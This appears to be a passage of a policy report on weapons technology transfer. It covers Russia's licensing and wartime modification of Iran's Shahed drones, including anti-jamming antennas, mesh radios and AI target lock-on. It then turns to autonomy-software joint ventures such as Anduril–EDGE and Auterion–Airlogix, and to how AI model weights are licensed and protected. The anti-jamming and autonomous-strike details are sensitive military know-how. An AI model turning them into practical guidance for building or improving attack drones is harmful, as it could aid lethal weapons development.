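The evidence on cost is weaker. A Ukrainian intelligence source told CNN that Russia paid an average of $200,000 a drone in 2022 and about $70,000 in 2025. The first figure is close to the contract price, which probably included know-how and Iran's profit, while the second appears to be the cost of making a drone in Russia. The fall therefore exaggerates how much more efficient production became. Babaiev (2025), in *Russia ramps up drone war with more than 6,000 Shaheds monthly*, cites a CSIS estimate of only $20,000 to $50,000 for a Shahed-136. Russia may still have been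 paying more to build each drone than Iran did, although by 2025 the Russian version carried more equipment.

### Modification in wartime

For the first three years, Russian engineers kept the drone's shape and changed the parts inside it or attached to it. CSIS's clearest example is the satellite navigation antenna. Ukraine jams satellite navigation with noise that overwhelms the weak signals from space, which sends drones off course. An antenna with several elements can compare what each one receives and cancel noise from particular directions. With four elements it can resist three jammers, and with eight it can resist seven.

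The original Iranian receiver had four antenna elements, as did the Russian Kometa-M4 that replaced it in mid-2023. By January 2025 some Gerans carried Chinese antennas with eight elements in a ring, and a 16-element version followed in March. By the end of the year the Izhevsk drones had a 16-element Kometa too. Izhevsk relied mostly on Russian antennas and Alabuga on Chinese ones, but they upgraded at a similar pace. Ukraine's jamming still worked to some extent. In early 2026 a Ukrainian air force official said it neutralised nearly half of the Gerans in some night attacks.

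The first Gerans flew a stored route and sent no data back. In November 2023 Ukrainians found one with a 4G modem in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail fin, along with two antennas and a portable power bank. Ukrainian analysts thought it reported the drone's position over Ukraine's own mobile network, so that planners could see where each drone had been lost and route the next ones around that spot. By early 2025 the modem setup had become a standard module with a Raspberry Pi minicomputer and two Chinese modems. Almost every Geran had one by June, still taped to the outside, and by the end of the year it was inside the body. A Geran shot down in September 2024 reportedly carried a Starlink satellite terminal, but Alabuga never made that a regular feature.

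In the summer of 2025 the factories began fitting Chinese mesh radios, which turn each drone into a relay for the others. An operator in Russia can pass commands along a chain of drones, and if Ukraine shoots one down, the signal takes another route. The system works only if enough drones are in the air, and by early 2026 all series had the radios. If a drone also has a camera, the operator can watch live video, look for targets and redirect the drone in flight, whereas the design Russia licensed was built to hit fixed coordinates. The Russian drones also gained heavier warheads, of up to about 100 kilograms, and in some cases air-to-air missiles for use against helicopters sent to shoot them down.

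CSIS concludes that engineers take weeks to respond to operators' needs with fixes. Its most precise evidence is a drone that Ukraine shot down on 15 October 2025, a week after the factory had installed its satellite receiver. That shows how fast a finished drone reaches the front, but design changes took longer. The modem took about two years to move from the taped box to the inside of the airframe. There were also failures. Ukraine's interception rate rose from 77 per cent in February 2024 to 97 per cent in May, which what appears to be a Russian technical report attributed to a flaw in an early eight-element Kometa. CSIS is not sure that Gerans carried that antenna, but they had no working eight-element model until the following January. Russia made all these changes without asking Iran for permission or parts, and the handover of blueprints and source code made that much easier.

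### Why swapping parts reached a ceiling

Better Ukrainian interceptors pushed Russia towards faster drones. Iran had already built a jet version, the Shahed-238, which Russia had used in Ukraine by January 2024. About a year later Russia was setting up its own production line for the Geran-3, which has a Chinese Telefly turbojet in the old delta-winged body. It could reach about 480 km/h, at least twice the speed of the propeller version.

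The Shahed's airframe was strong enough for a slow drone with a 50-horsepower engine, but it could not take the strain of jet speeds. When an aircraft doubles its speed, the air pushes on it four times as hard, and a turn of the same radius takes four times the acceleration. Engineers could keep adding antennas and modems because these put almost no extra load on the structure, but the strength of the wing limited how useful a jet engine could be.

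Russia therefore changed the airframe, which also meant reorganising its production lines.

| Model | In Russian use or production | Airframe | Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geran-2, M series | September 2022 | Iranian | Iranian piston engine |
| Geran-2, Ы series | 2023 | Iranian design, assembled at Alabuga | Iranian piston engine at first |
| Geran-2, К series | 2023 | Same shape, new materials, made in Izhevsk | Chinese piston engine |
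| Geran-3 | 2025 | Same shape | Chinese turbojet |
| Geran-4 | 2026 | Reinforced, more aerodynamic delta | Chinese turbojet, later one assembled at Alabuga |
| Geran-5 | January 2026 | Missile-like body with separate wings and tail | Chinese turbojet, later one assembled at Alabuga |

The Geran-4 has a top speed of about 500 km/h, hardly more than the Geran-3. Its advantage is that it can manoeuvre at 300 to 400 km/h without breaking up. Ukrainian intelligence reported in August 2026 that Russia had stopped making the Geran-3. According to Babel's *FT*, which relays a Financial Times investigation, Ukraine's air force intercepts about 60 per cent of jet drones and 90 to 95 per cent of other drones. At those rates, a jet drone is four to eight times as likely to get through.

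It is debatable how much of this is original Russian design. The Geran-4 is a variant of the Iranian delta-wing design. CSIS treats the Geran-5 as a break with that design, but Kyiv Independent's *American, European microchips found in Russia's latest missile-like drone* (2026) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence calls it a replica of another Iranian drone, the Karrar. If that is right, Russia moved from one Iranian airframe to another. Either way, Russia has kept developing the design, and in early autumn 2026 it introduced a Geran-5 variant that is 4 metres long instead of 6.5 and cruises at more than 450 km/h.

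### Where the AI came from

The contract papers list source code for the avionics, but the drone that Russia licensed had no known AI, and trained models came later. The licensed drone followed a stored route using satellite signals and an inertial unit, which estimates position from the drone's own movements.

In the best-documented case, Ukrainian forces shot down a Shahed of the new MS series near Sumy in June 2025. *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025), an entry in Ukrainian military intelligence's War & Sanctions database, identifies the drone's computer as an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit, a small commercial board for running AI models. Ukrinform's *New deadly Shaheds now fitted with camera, AI* reports that the drone also had an infrared camera. Investigators believed the computer compared the camera's images with stored models, either to improve guidance or to select targets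 automatically.

They also judged from the body material and electronics that Iran had built this drone, perhaps after joint work with Russia. The AI module may therefore be partly based on Iranian work. At the demonstration in April 2023, Iran had already shown the Alabuga delegation a "Seeker" version of the Shahed with an optical guidance kit in the nose.

Some Ukrainian officials went much further. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* quotes one who called the MS001 a "digital predator" that identifies targets on its own. Bondar (2026) cautions in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, another CSIS study, that such components show that the hardware for AI is present but do not confirm that the drone operates autonomously. The MS001 also had a radio modem and a subsystem for sending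 video or receiving commands, so a human could have chosen the target and left the computer to track it. Bondar does infer full autonomy for the V2U, an unrelated Russian drone with a similar Nvidia computer, partly because the versions recovered in late 2025 had no communication equipment.

Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, later told the Financial Times that an operator finds a target through the drone's camera and locks on to it, and the drone then attacks automatically. He said that almost all the jet drones now have such cameras. This autonomy is limited but useful, because jamming the radio link in the final seconds no longer protects the target.

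Ukrainian intelligence has found a navigation system called Susanin in the newest Geran-4 and Geran-5. UA.News' *Most of the foreign components of the new Russian Gerani-5 are manufactured* (2026) explains that Susanin keeps the drone on course without satellites by comparing camera images with stored reference pictures. It runs on a Chinese counterpart of the Raspberry Pi. Cruise missiles used image matching long before modern machine learning, so Susanin may not contain a trained model. In either case, adding AI to the Geran took a camera, a cheap computer and software, none of which Russia had to license from Iran. Bondar finds a similar pattern in other Russian AI work, much of which builds on foreign open-weight models.

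### Remaining dependence on foreign parts

Russia has replaced most of what it used to get from Iran, largely with parts from other countries. Frontelligence, in *Shaheds, Dollars, and Beijing*, argues that only China could have brought production up to its present scale. According to Shumlianskyi (2026), in *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology*, Chinese factories now make Geran-4 and Geran-5 flight computers specifically for Alabuga. A Chinese company also offered an alleged Alabuga supplier 500 mesh modems for about $3 million, or $6,000 each. Each modem would be nearly a tenth of the cost of a drone, based on the Ukrainian estimate of $70,000 per drone.

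Claims that production has moved to Russia need to be checked part by part. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Geran-4* (2026) relays a Ukrainian intelligence finding that a Russian engine made at Alabuga has replaced the Chinese Telefly. Shumlianskyi, who had access to examinations of the wreckage, writes that Alabuga assembles these engines from Chinese-made parts. Both can be true, because assembly can move to Russia while still depending on parts from China. The inertial navigation unit in the newest models still has the name of the Iranian original, Sadra, so some of the licensed technology seems to have survived every redesign.

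Bondar's count of AI-related parts is the most systematic. It starts from a Ukrainian intelligence database that listed more than 5,350 components from Russian weapons in January 2026. Bondar kept only the parts from unmanned aircraft that could support AI on board, which left 705: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. Companies headquartered in the United States made about 57 per cent of the processors, 69 per cent of the memory and 38 per cent of the sensors. Chinese companies accounted for less than 9 per cent of the total.

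This count covers all the Russian drones in the database, so it does not show the American share in a Geran. It includes every processor that could run an AI function, and a cheap controller counts as much as a Jetson. It also records where a manufacturer has its headquarters, which may not be where it made the chip or where Russia bought it. Bondar finds that most such electronics reach Russia through China and Hong Kong, so China matters far more to the supply than the 9 per cent figure suggests.

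Shumlianskyi reports that by May 2026 Chinese parts made up 65 per cent of the foreign electronics in Geran-2 drones. In one Geran-4 from August, however, 76 of 98 identified foreign components were American, as were 81 of 115 in a Geran-5 from September and 52 of 93 in the smaller Geran-5 variant. Russia can evidently find Chinese substitutes for parts in an established model, but it returns to American chips when it designs a new one.

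Kyiv Independent's *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (2026) describes a Geran-4 shot down in mid-August with 12 parts that investigators could date. Manufacturers made seven of them in 2026, three in 2025 and two in 2024, all after the 2022 export restrictions, so old stockpiles do not explain the American parts. The restrictions may raise prices and delay deliveries, as Ukrainian intelligence maintains, but they did not stop production of the newest drones.

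### The return flow to Iran

Cooperation changed direction after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Long War Journal collected reports from March 2026, based on Western intelligence, that Russia was sending Iran drones, food and medicine, and presumed that the drones were Russian-made versions of the Shahed-136. Paton Walsh, in *Russia is giving Iran specific advice on drone tactics*, cites a Western intelligence official who said Russia was also passing on tactics from the war in Ukraine for attacks on American and Gulf targets.

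*Russia shipping explosives, drone components to Iran to rebuild depleted arsenal* (World Israel News, 2026) summarises a European government document, obtained by NBC News in August, about Russian shipments across the Caspian Sea. More than two dozen Russian vessels reportedly helped carry TNT, ammunition and drone components to the Iranian port of Amirabad. According to the leaked contract papers, Alabuga's cargo had left Iran from the same port a few years earlier. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, inferred that American and Israeli strikes had damaged Iran's drone factories. If so, Iran, the licensor, now needed parts from Russia, its licensee. A Russian official dismissed the report as fake news.

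The evidence that Iran has received the best Russian models is weaker. The Financial Times reported in September that Tehran had asked for advanced Gerans this year, according to Ynet's *Iran seeks Russia’s jet-powered upgrade of its Shahed drones*, but the request does not show that Russia delivered them. Military Times' *Russia and Iran deepen weapons partnership amid wars in Ukraine, Middle East* (2026) quotes ISW's description of a "complete technological feedback loop", which ISW qualified with "if confirmed". Sherman treats the return of drones with improved navigation as established. Together, the reports make some return flow from Russia to Iran very likely, but its size and the models involved remain uncertain.

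Iran could probably adopt the smaller improvements quickly and with little retooling, because Russia designed the antennas, modems and cameras for an airframe that Iranian factories already make. A Geran-4 or Geran-5 would require new production lines, as it did in Russia. Russia may also be helping Iran with other weapons. Military Times cites a Financial Times investigation that found Russian specialists had been assisting Iran with supersonic cruise missiles since 2023.

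Iran has also spread the Shahed beyond Russia. Yemen's Houthis used it against Saudi Arabia in 2019, three years before the Russian deal. In June 2023 the US government said that Iran had offered drone production technology and facilities to Tajikistan as well as Russia. CNN's analysts expected Alabuga's expansion to give Russia enough drones to export, which would make it a competitor of Iran, its licensor.

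### Copies without a licence

The United States and China have copied the Shahed without Iran's consent. SpektreWorks reverse-engineered it to make the American LUCAS, which was first used in combat in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. China showed its version, the Feilong-300D, at an air show in 2024.

SpektreWorks got its American copy into combat quickly without Iranian blueprints or instructors, but it worked in a country with a large aerospace industry and long experience of drones. Russia had a limited drone industry in 2022 and was at war, and sanctions had closed off its usual suppliers. For $1.75 billion, it got kits that workers could assemble immediately, designs that already worked and help from people who had built the drones before. Legal permission was probably the least valuable part of the licence, since Iran could hardly have enforced a claim against Russia.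 Kupol replaced the main Iranian components quickly, which suggests that the deal was most valuable in its first year or so. Without it, Russia would probably still have produced a similar drone, but later and after more mistakes.

Copying an airframe also does not give a manufacturer the ability to keep changing it. CSIS doubts that American manufacturers could modify a drone as quickly as Russia does. Pentagon programmes usually rely on one main contractor, whereas Russia had two factories working on the same drone. American rules also require formal approval for changes to a weapon in service and treat commercial parts as a risk. CSIS admits that most of these rules exist for defensible reasons. Russia launches so many drones that it can tolerate failures, and it accepts that a good share of the drones will be experiments.

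Chinese companies already make engines, antennas, mesh radios and flight computers for the Geran, and they have spent years filling Russian orders. China would therefore have to develop very little to produce its own version of the Shahed in large numbers. However, its Feilong-300D has no known war record, and an air-show model is not evidence of mass production or of performance in combat.

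## Joint ventures that build drones around licensed autonomy software

When Iran licensed the Shahed to Russia, it promised the source code for the avionics along with the blueprints. Companies that sell AI-based autonomy software tend to offer less. In their 2025 and 2026 deals with partners in the Gulf, Germany and India, the supplier keeps developing the software and the partner builds aircraft around it. Whether the partner ends up with a capability of its own depends on contract terms that the companies mostly keep secret.

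### How the partners divide the work

In a typical defence joint venture, according to a guide on the legal website Mondaq, one partner contributes intellectual property such as software or AI, and the other contributes factories, supply chains, government certifications and access to customers. The software can come from the poorer country. For example, Interfax-Ukraine reports a memorandum between DOD Solution, an Estonian-Ukrainian developer of onboard autonomy, and Canada's Draganfly, which would do the engineering and integration.

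Partners often pay in instalments tied to stages of the technology transfer, with a right to leave at each stage. They also negotiate how to divide the shares. EDGE, the state-backed arms group of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), holds 51 per cent of its ventures at home and 49 per cent of those in a partner's country. A majority of the shares gives EDGE control of the company, but not of the code if the company only licenses the software.

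Autonomy software has several parts, and a supplier can hand over some without the others. Suppliers normally keep the source code, which is the program as engineers write it, and ship only the compiled version, which a drone's computer can run but people can hardly read or change. The supplier can also encrypt the weights of the trained models inside it, or tie them to its own hardware. To change a model, engineers also need retraining tools: labelled images, simulators, training scripts and tests. They need combat data, such as video and flight logs, to find where the current version fails.

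If an enemy starts covering its vehicles with a kind of netting that wasn't in the model's training data, a partner with only compiled software has to send its video to the supplier and wait for an update. A partner that also has the weights and the retraining tools can label the new images, fine-tune the model and test it at home, perhaps within days.

### Anduril and EDGE

Anduril, a Californian company, makes drones and Lattice, the AI software that runs them. In November 2025, Anduril and EDGE announced a joint venture, the EDGE–Anduril Production Alliance. Its first product is Omen, a drone about three metres tall that takes off standing on its tail and tips forward to fly like an aeroplane. According to Valpolini's *EDGE and Anduril join forces to widen commercial footprint*, Anduril began work on Omen in 2019 and flew dozens of small-scale models. Breaking Defense's *Anduril, EDGE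 ink joint venture for drone sales* (2025) reports that limits on propulsion delayed the project until a partnership with Archer Aviation, an American aircraft company, provided a hybrid-electric system.

Anduril says it has already spent $850 million on autonomy and on vertical take-off aircraft of this size, and EDGE is adding nearly $200 million. The UAE has ordered 50 Omens at a price Anduril would not disclose. EDGE's investment works out to almost $4 million for each of those aircraft, and Valpolini notes that the purchase price is separate. The companies want to reach full-rate production by the end of 2028. The factory in the UAE would supply Emirati and other allied customers, while Anduril would build any American orders in Ohio. If the venture failed, Anduril could therefore keep making Omen, but EDGE would still need software for its aircraft.

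EDGE Group and Anduril announced the deal in a joint statement, published by Zawya as *EDGE Group and Anduril Industries to form landmark UAE-US joint venture*. They said that they were still settling the details in line with the necessary US and UAE approvals, and that individual activities might need approval too. Any technical assistance from Anduril's engineers can depend as much on the US government's permission as on the contract.

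The aircraft's design may make these approvals easier. Valpolini writes that neither the basic airframe nor the core of Lattice is a military item, because the sensitive technology is in the payloads. An Anduril executive told Breaking Defense that both countries' export controls would apply once Omen carried military mission systems. The partners can therefore offer Omen without those systems for disaster relief or mobile phone coverage, though even this version may need an export licence as a dual-use item. Military customers still need the controlled parts, such as sensors or electronic-warfare equipment, so the US government keeps most of its influence over the versions that matter to it.

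According to the joint statement, EDGE gets "access to Anduril's continuously updated Lattice software platform" for systems within the venture's scope. "Access" could mean anything from running compiled software to working on the code. The promise of continuous updates suggests that Anduril will remain the developer.

Anduril also plans a 50,000-square-foot research and simulation centre in the UAE, where engineers will design, prototype and test. The centre may transfer more skill than the factory, since workers learn little about how a drone's software makes decisions by assembling its airframe. But Anduril owns the centre, so local engineers who train there will work for Anduril. EDGE will gain their skills only if they later change employers or the venture gives them joint projects.

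### Auterion, Airlogix and Skyfall

Auterion, based in Virginia with large offices in Munich and Zurich, makes an operating system for other companies' drones. At the Munich Security Conference in February, Auterion (2026) announced a joint venture with Airlogix, a Ukrainian manufacturer whose drones are already used in combat. The German and Ukrainian governments support the venture. The year before, Ukraine had launched Build with Ukraine, a programme to make its weapons in partner countries, where factories are safer from Russian missiles and can draw on foreign money.

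This venture splits the work between more parties than Omen does. The airframes and combat experience come from Ukraine, the software from a US-German company and the factory from Germany. Ukraine's armed forces are the customer, and the German defence ministry coordinates the supply. In April the German and Ukrainian governments signed a cooperation agreement that let the venture start on its first production contract, for thousands of strike drones. Auterion (2026) called the contract the largest German production order so far for heavy autonomous strike drones, but did not give a price.

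Janes reported that the Auterion Airlogix joint venture aimed to build more than 5,000 drones a year. There are two types, one with an X-shaped wing and a larger one with a delta wing. *Auterion Airlogix JV's UAVs for Ukraine to include swarming capability* (Rozouvan, 2026) places the first factory near Munich and reports plans for a second in eastern Germany. In late April, the first deliveries were still months away. By July, Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, was citing work with Airlogix on more than 5,000 units, according to *Auterion’s CEO on drone warfare, interceptors, and the operating system for autonomy* (Biggs, 2026). That figure probably refers to drones ordered, because a factory that had just opened could hardly have delivered a full year's output.

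The contract with Skyfall, a Ukrainian company known for its Vampire bomber drone, covers 50,000 drones, ten times as many. Meier put Auterion's total for the year at more than 100,000 systems, so Skyfall may account for up to half of it. The order is further along than the joint venture. According to a headline on Auterion's press page, the two companies only "intend to form" one to build drones in Germany for Ukraine.

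The Airlogix drones will carry AuterionOS, which can guide them through the last part of an attack and navigate without satellites. They will also be able to run Nemyx, Auterion's software for controlling swarms. In a live-fire test in Florida in January 2026, one operator used Nemyx to direct three drones at three separate targets, assigning the objectives and authorising the strikes. That test is weak evidence of how the software will handle hundreds of drones under jamming. Production can begin without stronger evidence because Auterion can improve the software after the drones are built.

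Production in Germany takes place under Ukrainian export permissions, so Kyiv keeps some control over where its designs go. Germany gets a working production line and a workforce that knows how to build Ukrainian drones. The German armed forces are not buying any of the drones for now, although Auterion expects the line could eventually supply both countries. If it did, Germany would depend on Ukraine for the airframe and on Auterion for the software, even though the drones were built in Germany.

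### XTEND and Rayonix

XTEND was founded in Tel Aviv and is now based in Florida. Its drones run on the XOS operating system, which handles much of the flying while a human directs the mission. In March 2026, XTEND appointed Rayonix, an Indian defence technology company, as its exclusive manufacturer and distributor in India. Shephard Media's *India’s drone industry ambitions accelerate with Xtend technology transfer deal* describes the deal as a move from importing to "owning the capability".

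XTEND's (2026) announced terms are much narrower. The exclusive rights cover only selected models, and both the rights and the $11 million in payments depend on Rayonix meeting commercial milestones and complying with regulations. Rayonix will set up manufacturing in India, as well as testing and distribution, with help from a technology-transfer programme that XTEND did not detail. XTEND will keep its XOS software proprietary. Its chief executive said the deal supports sovereign manufacturing "while preserving the integrity of our software-first autonomy architecture".

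Six weeks later, Aviation Defence Universe (2026) reported that Magellanic Cloud, a Mumbai technology company, had formed a joint venture with Rayonix, also valued at about $11 million. Magellanic described itself as XTEND's exclusive partner for selected models. The matching sum suggests that Magellanic had joined the existing deal, but it is unclear from the announcements how the two Indian companies share the rights.

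The $11 million price is another reason to doubt that India is buying the technology itself. Russia agreed to pay Iran about 160 times as much for a deal that included the code. Eleven million dollars could pay for a modest assembly and testing operation with some instruction, but probably not for the code of a company that has more than 10,000 systems in use in over 30 countries and intends to license the same code elsewhere.

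### Who owns the improvements and the combat data

None of these contracts is public, so a supplier's standard terms are the best guide to what it would normally grant. A joint venture may well have negotiated better terms.

Auterion's *End User License And Right To Use Agreement* lets the customer use one copy of the software, only on the hardware where it was first installed. The customer therefore pays for every copy, although copies cost the supplier almost nothing. The customer may not modify or decompile the software, build anything derived from it, or show anyone else the results of benchmark tests. Auterion owns all improvements, including any that the customer makes. Under these terms, if an Airlogix engineer found a better way to resist jamming and built it into AuterionOS, Auterion would own the result.

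The customer owns the non-public data it provides, but Auterion may use data from the customer's use of its services to train its own AI, as long as it aggregates the data and removes identifying details. With more than 100,000 systems in a year, spread over many manufacturers, Auterion could learn from far more flights than any one partner could from its own logs.

Ukraine's government has unusually strong bargaining power here because it has more footage of drone warfare than any Western supplier could collect on test ranges. Reuters reported in January 2026 that the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, planned to let allies train AI models on this data. Ukraine can trade access to the footage for weapons or software, but it loses much of its bargaining power if the terms of each software licence automatically give suppliers the footage.

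| Deal | Source code | Weights and retraining tools | Combat and flight data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril–EDGE | Not public; EDGE has "access" to Lattice | Not public | Not public |
| Auterion–Airlogix and Auterion–Skyfall | Not public; Auterion's standard licence forbids modification | Not public; improvements belong to Auterion under the standard licence | Not public; under the standard licence the customer owns its data and Auterion may train on an aggregated form |
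| XTEND–Rayonix | XOS stays proprietary; XTEND announced no release of code | Not public; the technology-transfer programme might include some tools | Not public |

### Selling the tools to develop autonomy

Shield AI, an American company that makes the V-BAT drone, also makes Hivemind, software that can fly an aircraft without satellite navigation or a radio link. The company licenses both finished versions for particular aircraft and Hivemind Enterprise, the tools engineers use to build such software. Korea Aerospace Industries, which makes South Korea's KF-21 fighter, agreed in 2025 to use Hivemind Enterprise to develop AI pilots for its own unmanned aircraft.

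With a finished autopilot, the buyer's engineers can set routes, speeds and limits, but they have to ask the supplier for any behaviour it did not foresee. A development kit lets them write that behaviour themselves. They might start with a rule for how two drones divide a search area, run it thousands of times in a simulator with different winds and failures, and look at the runs that went wrong. They then fly the corrected version on a real aircraft and use the flight logs to make the simulator more accurate. After a few rounds they have a new behaviour and, more usefully, some practice in making the next one. That practice gives them tacit knowledge that buyers of a finished product never get, and they keep it when the licence ends.

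The licence that Anduril published in April 2025 for its Lattice developer kit combines generous and restrictive terms. Developers own the applications they write, which is better for them than Auterion's rule on improvements. But they may use the kit only for applications that work with Anduril's technology, and Anduril alone decides what counts as compatible. Anduril can change the kit without notice in ways that stop older applications from working with it, or withdraw it. When the licence ends, developers must delete their copies.

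A developer in that position would keep its own code but lose the platform it runs on. It could move a search pattern or a method of dividing up targets to another platform with some rewriting, but code full of calls to Lattice would be mostly useless elsewhere. The terms of Shield AI's contract with Korea Aerospace Industries are not public. The Korean company already designs fighters, so it would be better placed than most licensees to rebuild what it lost.

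### The FS-X fighter

In the late 1980s, a supplier withheld software that Japan then had to rebuild. Japan wanted to design its own successor to the Mitsubishi F-1 attack jet, but under American pressure it agreed to develop a modified F-16 with the United States. The project was known as the FS-X, and the finished aircraft as the F-2. Japan paid for development and put Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in charge, with the F-16's maker, General Dynamics, as the main American subcontractor.

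The two governments signed a memorandum in November 1988. Members of Congress protested that Japan would use the technology to compete with American aircraft makers, and in 1989 the new Bush administration tightened the terms. American firms were to get about 40 per cent of the production work. The United States would share the F-16's design but withhold some of its most sensitive software, including the source code for flight control.

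The F-16 cannot fly without that software. Its designers made it unstable so that it would turn faster, and no pilot could react quickly enough to keep it steady. A computer reads the sensors many times a second and moves the control surfaces to correct each deviation. The source code contains the control laws, which determine how far each surface moves for a given push on the stick at a given speed and height. Compiled code would have been enough for an ordinary F-16, but Mitsubishi lengthened the fuselage and made the wing about a quarter larger, so the aircraft responded differently and needed new control laws.

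Mitsubishi and its Japanese suppliers therefore wrote their own flight-control software. They had a head start because Japanese engineers had already converted a T-2 jet trainer to computerised flight control and flown it as a research aircraft in the mid-1980s. The FS-X first flew in October 1995, and the F-2 entered service in 2000.

Two American studies from 1995 cast doubt on how much Washington gained from its restrictions. *Troubled Partnership*, Lorell's history published by the RAND research institute, describes how a project that American officials intended as a modest change to the F-16 became a largely Japanese fighter. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, stated its conclusion in its report's title, *Progress on the FS-X Enhances Japanese Aerospace Capabilities*.

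Withholding the code probably delayed the aircraft and made it more expensive. The estimated cost of development roughly doubled and the aircraft arrived years late, but the new wing, the Japanese radar and the political quarrel also contributed, and software's share is hard to determine. Japan ended up with 94 production aircraft that each cost far more than an F-16. It also gained a team that had written flight-control software for a modern fighter, and code it could change without US permission. If the United States had supplied the source code, Japan would have had a cheaper aircraft sooner but less reason to learn to write its own. The commercial threat that worried Congress never materialised, and Mitsubishi cancelled its later attempt to build a regional airliner in 2023.

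The terms on improvements worked better for the United States. Japan had to hand over for free whatever it developed from F-16 technology, and let American firms buy technology it had developed independently. Lockheed, which had bought General Dynamics' fighter business, obtained Japan's method for making large composite wing structures this way. Auterion's standard licence goes further. Auterion owns every improvement to its software, and the licence has no separate category for the customer's own inventions.

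### Whether partners can replace the supplier

A supplier can keep a partner dependent without a remote off switch, because it can stop sending updates. Software for a war like Ukraine's goes out of date as quickly as the Geran's antennas did. Auterion's standard terms allow it to suspend a customer's use if the law forbids supply, if the customer has not paid, or if Auterion sees a threat to its intellectual property. It has no obligation to develop updates. Without them, a partner with a full production line could end up making drones that hit fewer targets every month.

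A partner that lost AuterionOS could still fly its drones with PX4, a free, open-source flight controller. Meier, who created PX4 in 2011, writes in *The Sky's the Limit for Open-source Drone Tech* that it is at the heart of Auterion's work, and the Dronecode Foundation explains that its permissive licence lets anyone use it. The partner would have to replace the parts that Auterion added, such as target guidance and swarm control. For simpler drones, it could buy guidance modules from a competitor such as The Fourth Law.

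The FS-X supports the view that local engineers can learn enough, but Japan was then the world's second-largest economy and needed about a decade. Its engineers could also work out control laws from aerodynamics, wind tunnels and test flights, but a model that recognises targets requires thousands of labelled images of those targets, and a country at peace may have no way to collect them. Testing is easier with small drones, because engineers can try new software on a cheap drone and accept a crash, which nobody would do with a fighter.

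EDGE is the best candidate among the current partners. Khaleej Times' *Million-dollar missiles to cheaper drones* (2026) describes two EDGE interceptors, SHADOW 3 and VORTEX-E, which use AI and visual guidance to hit hostile drones. After Iran attacked the UAE in 2026, EDGE moved to three shifts, and its chief technology officer spoke of updating systems within hours. According to its chairman, locally developed systems accounted for 80 to 85 per cent of the drones intercepted. This figure is the company's own and includes electronic jamming, so it is weak evidence of how well the AI works.

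EDGE unveiled the SHADOW 3 interceptor early in 2025, months before the joint venture, and the VORTEX-E interceptor in the same month as Omen, so its engineers could already build guidance software without learning how from Anduril. This makes it more likely that they could take over parts of Omen's. But steering a small interceptor into a drone is a much narrower task than coordinating several large aircraft over the sea, and EDGE may find it cheaper to keep paying for Lattice even if it could replace it.

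Airlogix and Skyfall depend on Auterion less than you would expect from the licence terms. They own the airframes, their customer has the combat data, and Auterion makes no drones, so it needs theirs to get its software to the battlefield. Rayonix has the weakest position because it owns neither the design nor the software of the drones it builds, and it can lose its exclusive rights by missing a sales target. Unless the technology-transfer programme includes retraining tools and engineers to teach their use, Rayonix will mostly learn to assemble and test drones. That would help it supply the Indian army, but XTEND would still decide what the drones can do.

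## Licensing model weights to companies and governments

Auterion and XTEND have to install their software on every drone they equip, so copies leave the companies' possession, even if nobody can read them. The developer of a large general-purpose model can keep the weights on its own servers while people use the model from anywhere. It gives up some of that control only if the weights are moved closer to the customer under the licence.

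| Form of licence | Who could copy the file | Who can modify the model | After a quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting by the developer | The developer | The developer, at the customer's request | The developer can end all use at once |
| Hosting in the customer's country | Whoever holds the administrator accounts and the keys | The same people, within the licence | Use continues only if local staff can run the machines alone |
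| Sealed on-premises deployment | The supplier; the customer only by defeating the hardware | The customer, with the supplier's tools | The model runs until its key expires or the machine fails |
| Full licence to weights and methods | The customer | The customer | Use continues, perhaps with a lawsuit, but new versions stop |

### Where the file sits

Many developers that host their own models will fine-tune one for a customer. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains the model and keeps the result on its own machines. The result is often an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the base model and is useless without it. If their relationship breaks down, the customer therefore loses access to its fine-tuned version as well as the base model, and keeps only its examples and any answers it has saved.

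Moving the machines to the customer's country changes which government can seize them, but encrypted weights on a seized disk are useful only to someone who can decrypt them. If a local company runs the machines with full administrator rights and the weights are unencrypted, its staff could copy them in minutes. If the supplier's engineers hold the accounts and keys, a government that seizes the machines gets the chips but not the model. A supplier that controls the data centre can also limit how fast data leaves it. At a cap of 1 megabyte a second, which is plenty for text, a 1-terabyte file would take more than 11 days to copy out, long enough that someone might notice.

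Microsoft has started selling the right to modify a model without handing the model over. Dobler (2026), in *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen*, reports that companies will be able to license and adapt the weights of Microsoft's MAI models, but may run them only in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. A customer that left Azure would presumably have to start again with another model.

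In a sealed deployment, the supplier installs encrypted weights on a machine in the customer's building. Google has sold Gemini in this form since 2025, including for sites with no outside connection, and Singaporean government agencies were among the first customers. The customer's data never leaves the building, and the customer is not supposed to be able to read the weights, though this protection depends on the hardware.

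Under a full licence the customer gets weights it can read, and only the law stops it from doing whatever it likes with them.

### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models

Microsoft has something close to a full licence from OpenAI, a leading developer that it has backed since 2019. It held about 27 per cent of OpenAI in October 2025, when the two companies signed a new agreement. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) announced, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Its rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods used to develop models, last through 2030 or until a panel of experts verifies that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), whichever comes first. The research category excludes the architecture, the weights and the code for running and fine-tuning models, so Microsoft keeps its rights to these.

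By 2031 at the latest, Microsoft could still run and fine-tune OpenAI's models but would have no claim to the methods for making new ones. Arms makers separate designs from know-how in much the same way, though they seldom set an end date for each. The agreement's definition of research may matter more than its dates, because it includes models that OpenAI intends only for internal use or research. If OpenAI keeps its strongest models in-house, Microsoft's claim to them is therefore weaker than its claim to the models OpenAI sells.

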